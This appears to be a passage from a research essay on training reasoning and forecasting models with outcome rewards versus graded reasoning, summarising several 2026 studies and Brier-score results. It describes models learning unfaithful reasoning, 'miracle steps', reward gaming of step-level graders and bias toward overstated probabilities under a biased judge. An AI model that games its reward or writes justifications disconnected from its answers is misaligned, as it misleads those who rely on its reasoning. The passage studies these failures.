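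Models that reason about images show a clearer mismatch between reasoning and answers. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual problems with outcome rewards and used another model to check whether each chain of thought supported its answer. In one example, the chain of thought arrives at −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct. During training, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of all answers that did not match their reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The score hardly changed when counting only correct answers that the reasoning supported, going from 47.3% to 47.4%.

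Outcome training does not always make reasoning worse. Wen and colleagues found that in maths, it raised the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. In *FaithRL* (2026), training with GRPO did not meaningfully change the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supported. The effect seems to depend on the task and the starting model, as we would expect if the reward reinforces good reasoning only where it improves the answer.

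A forecaster can't remember the result of an event that hasn't happened, so this kind of miracle step should disappear on new questions, unless training repeats old questions or an article leaks the answer. But a forecaster can still adopt a base rate, or a probability quoted in an article, and write the justification afterwards. It can also give a number that its reasoning contradicts, as happened in the football study before the researchers shielded the reasoning from the reward.

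Checking the reasoning is also harder in forecasting than in maths. A mathematician can confirm that a step is invalid, but even after a vote, experts may still disagree about how much a senator's remark should have changed the forecast.

### Rewarding the reasoning directly

If outcomes can't separate two arguments that lead to the same forecast, a developer can also reward good reasoning. This has worked in maths. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking rubric for each problem, trained a small model to grade solutions by these rubrics, and replaced the outcome reward with the grades. On a set of competition problems, the share that the model being graded solved with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the longer solutions had more places to go wrong.

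Of the solutions the grader gave full marks, 17.6% still reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades that the small model learned from, and did the final checking. That could have favoured the new method, but a comparison with human markers found no such bias.

In forecasting, Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 entirely on reasoning quality. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences and the basis for each probability, without knowing the outcomes. Fabricated facts and other serious faults earned −1. In the main version, the forecaster regularly summarised its evidence and beliefs, cleared the rest of its working text, and received a separate grade for each stretch of research. It learned to do this from examples before reinforcement learning began. These are the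 resulting Brier scores:

| Training | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Reasoning reward with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning reward with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Summaries and examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Summaries, examples and PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Summaries, examples and GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The best version beat much larger models on both sets, so training a model on grades for its reasoning can improve its forecasts even without outcomes. But the same rubric made the Polymarket forecasts worse in one version and much better in another. The Polymarket questions also come from a single week, and there are too few to trust differences of 0.01 or 0.02. Chai and colleagues did not train the same model on outcomes, so we can't tell from the experiment which reward works better.

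They also prove that such a reward is ideal if the grade equals the expected final reward given everything so far. Using the grade in place of the outcome then leaves the average update unchanged and removes the luck of later events. Singh and colleagues got the same benefit from historical win rates in football. But the theorem assumes a perfectly calibrated judge, and more data does not remove an ordinary judge's errors.

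Even a small bias in the judge can distort forecasts. Suppose a developer adds the judge's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the Brier reward, and the grade rises by 0.02 for every ten percentage points added to the forecast. If r is the forecast and q is the event's probability, the expected reward then contains −(r − q)² + 0.2r, which is highest at r = q + 0.1. The model would learn to overstate every probability by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

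Judges do have such preferences. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, human ratings of explanations correlated at 0.62 with a measure of their length, although length was essentially unrelated to forecast accuracy. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a general-purpose model was a worse judge than one trained for the task, and suggests that the general-purpose model gave too much credit to fluent, plausible text. Lee and colleagues propose training judges for forecasting on experts' comparisons of pairs of explanations. But the experts would need to compare the explanations before the outcome is known, or they may favour whichever one pointed to what happened.

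A model can also score well on an automatic measure of reasoning without reasoning well. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a tiny model for each step that matched a reference solution to a school maths problem. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 53.8% under an outcome reward. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its chains of thought were logically well formed, compared with 40% under the outcome reward, because it wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. When the reward put 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer, 60% of the chains were well formed.

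Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning can fail too. Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the outcome reward and improved both measures without losing accuracy, but *Why2Speak* (2026) found no improvement from a similar reward on a different task. Its explanation is that a model can come to depend on having some text before its answer, regardless of the content. The study also found that repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards, so any result from a single run calls for caution.

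A judge does less harm if it only breaks ties between answers that earned the same outcome reward. Jia and colleagues had a judge rank the correct answers to each problem by the quality of their reasoning, then moved reward from the worse answers to the better ones without changing the average reward. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and the share of answers that were both correct and supported by their reasoning rose to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% under the outcome reward alone. Grading each answer separately achieved 52.3%, and those grades varied more than the rankings when the researchers repeated the judging.

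A forecasting developer could apply the same idea to rollouts that give nearly the same probability for the same question. The judge would then compare the inflation argument with the Friday argument at 30%. Its bonuses would average zero at each forecast, so they would not directly reward higher or lower numbers. The judge's preferences about writing style would still influence what the model writes, which could perhaps affect the model's later forecasts. Testing the method would require fresh outcomes to check the forecasts, and experts who had no part in training the judge to check the reasoning.
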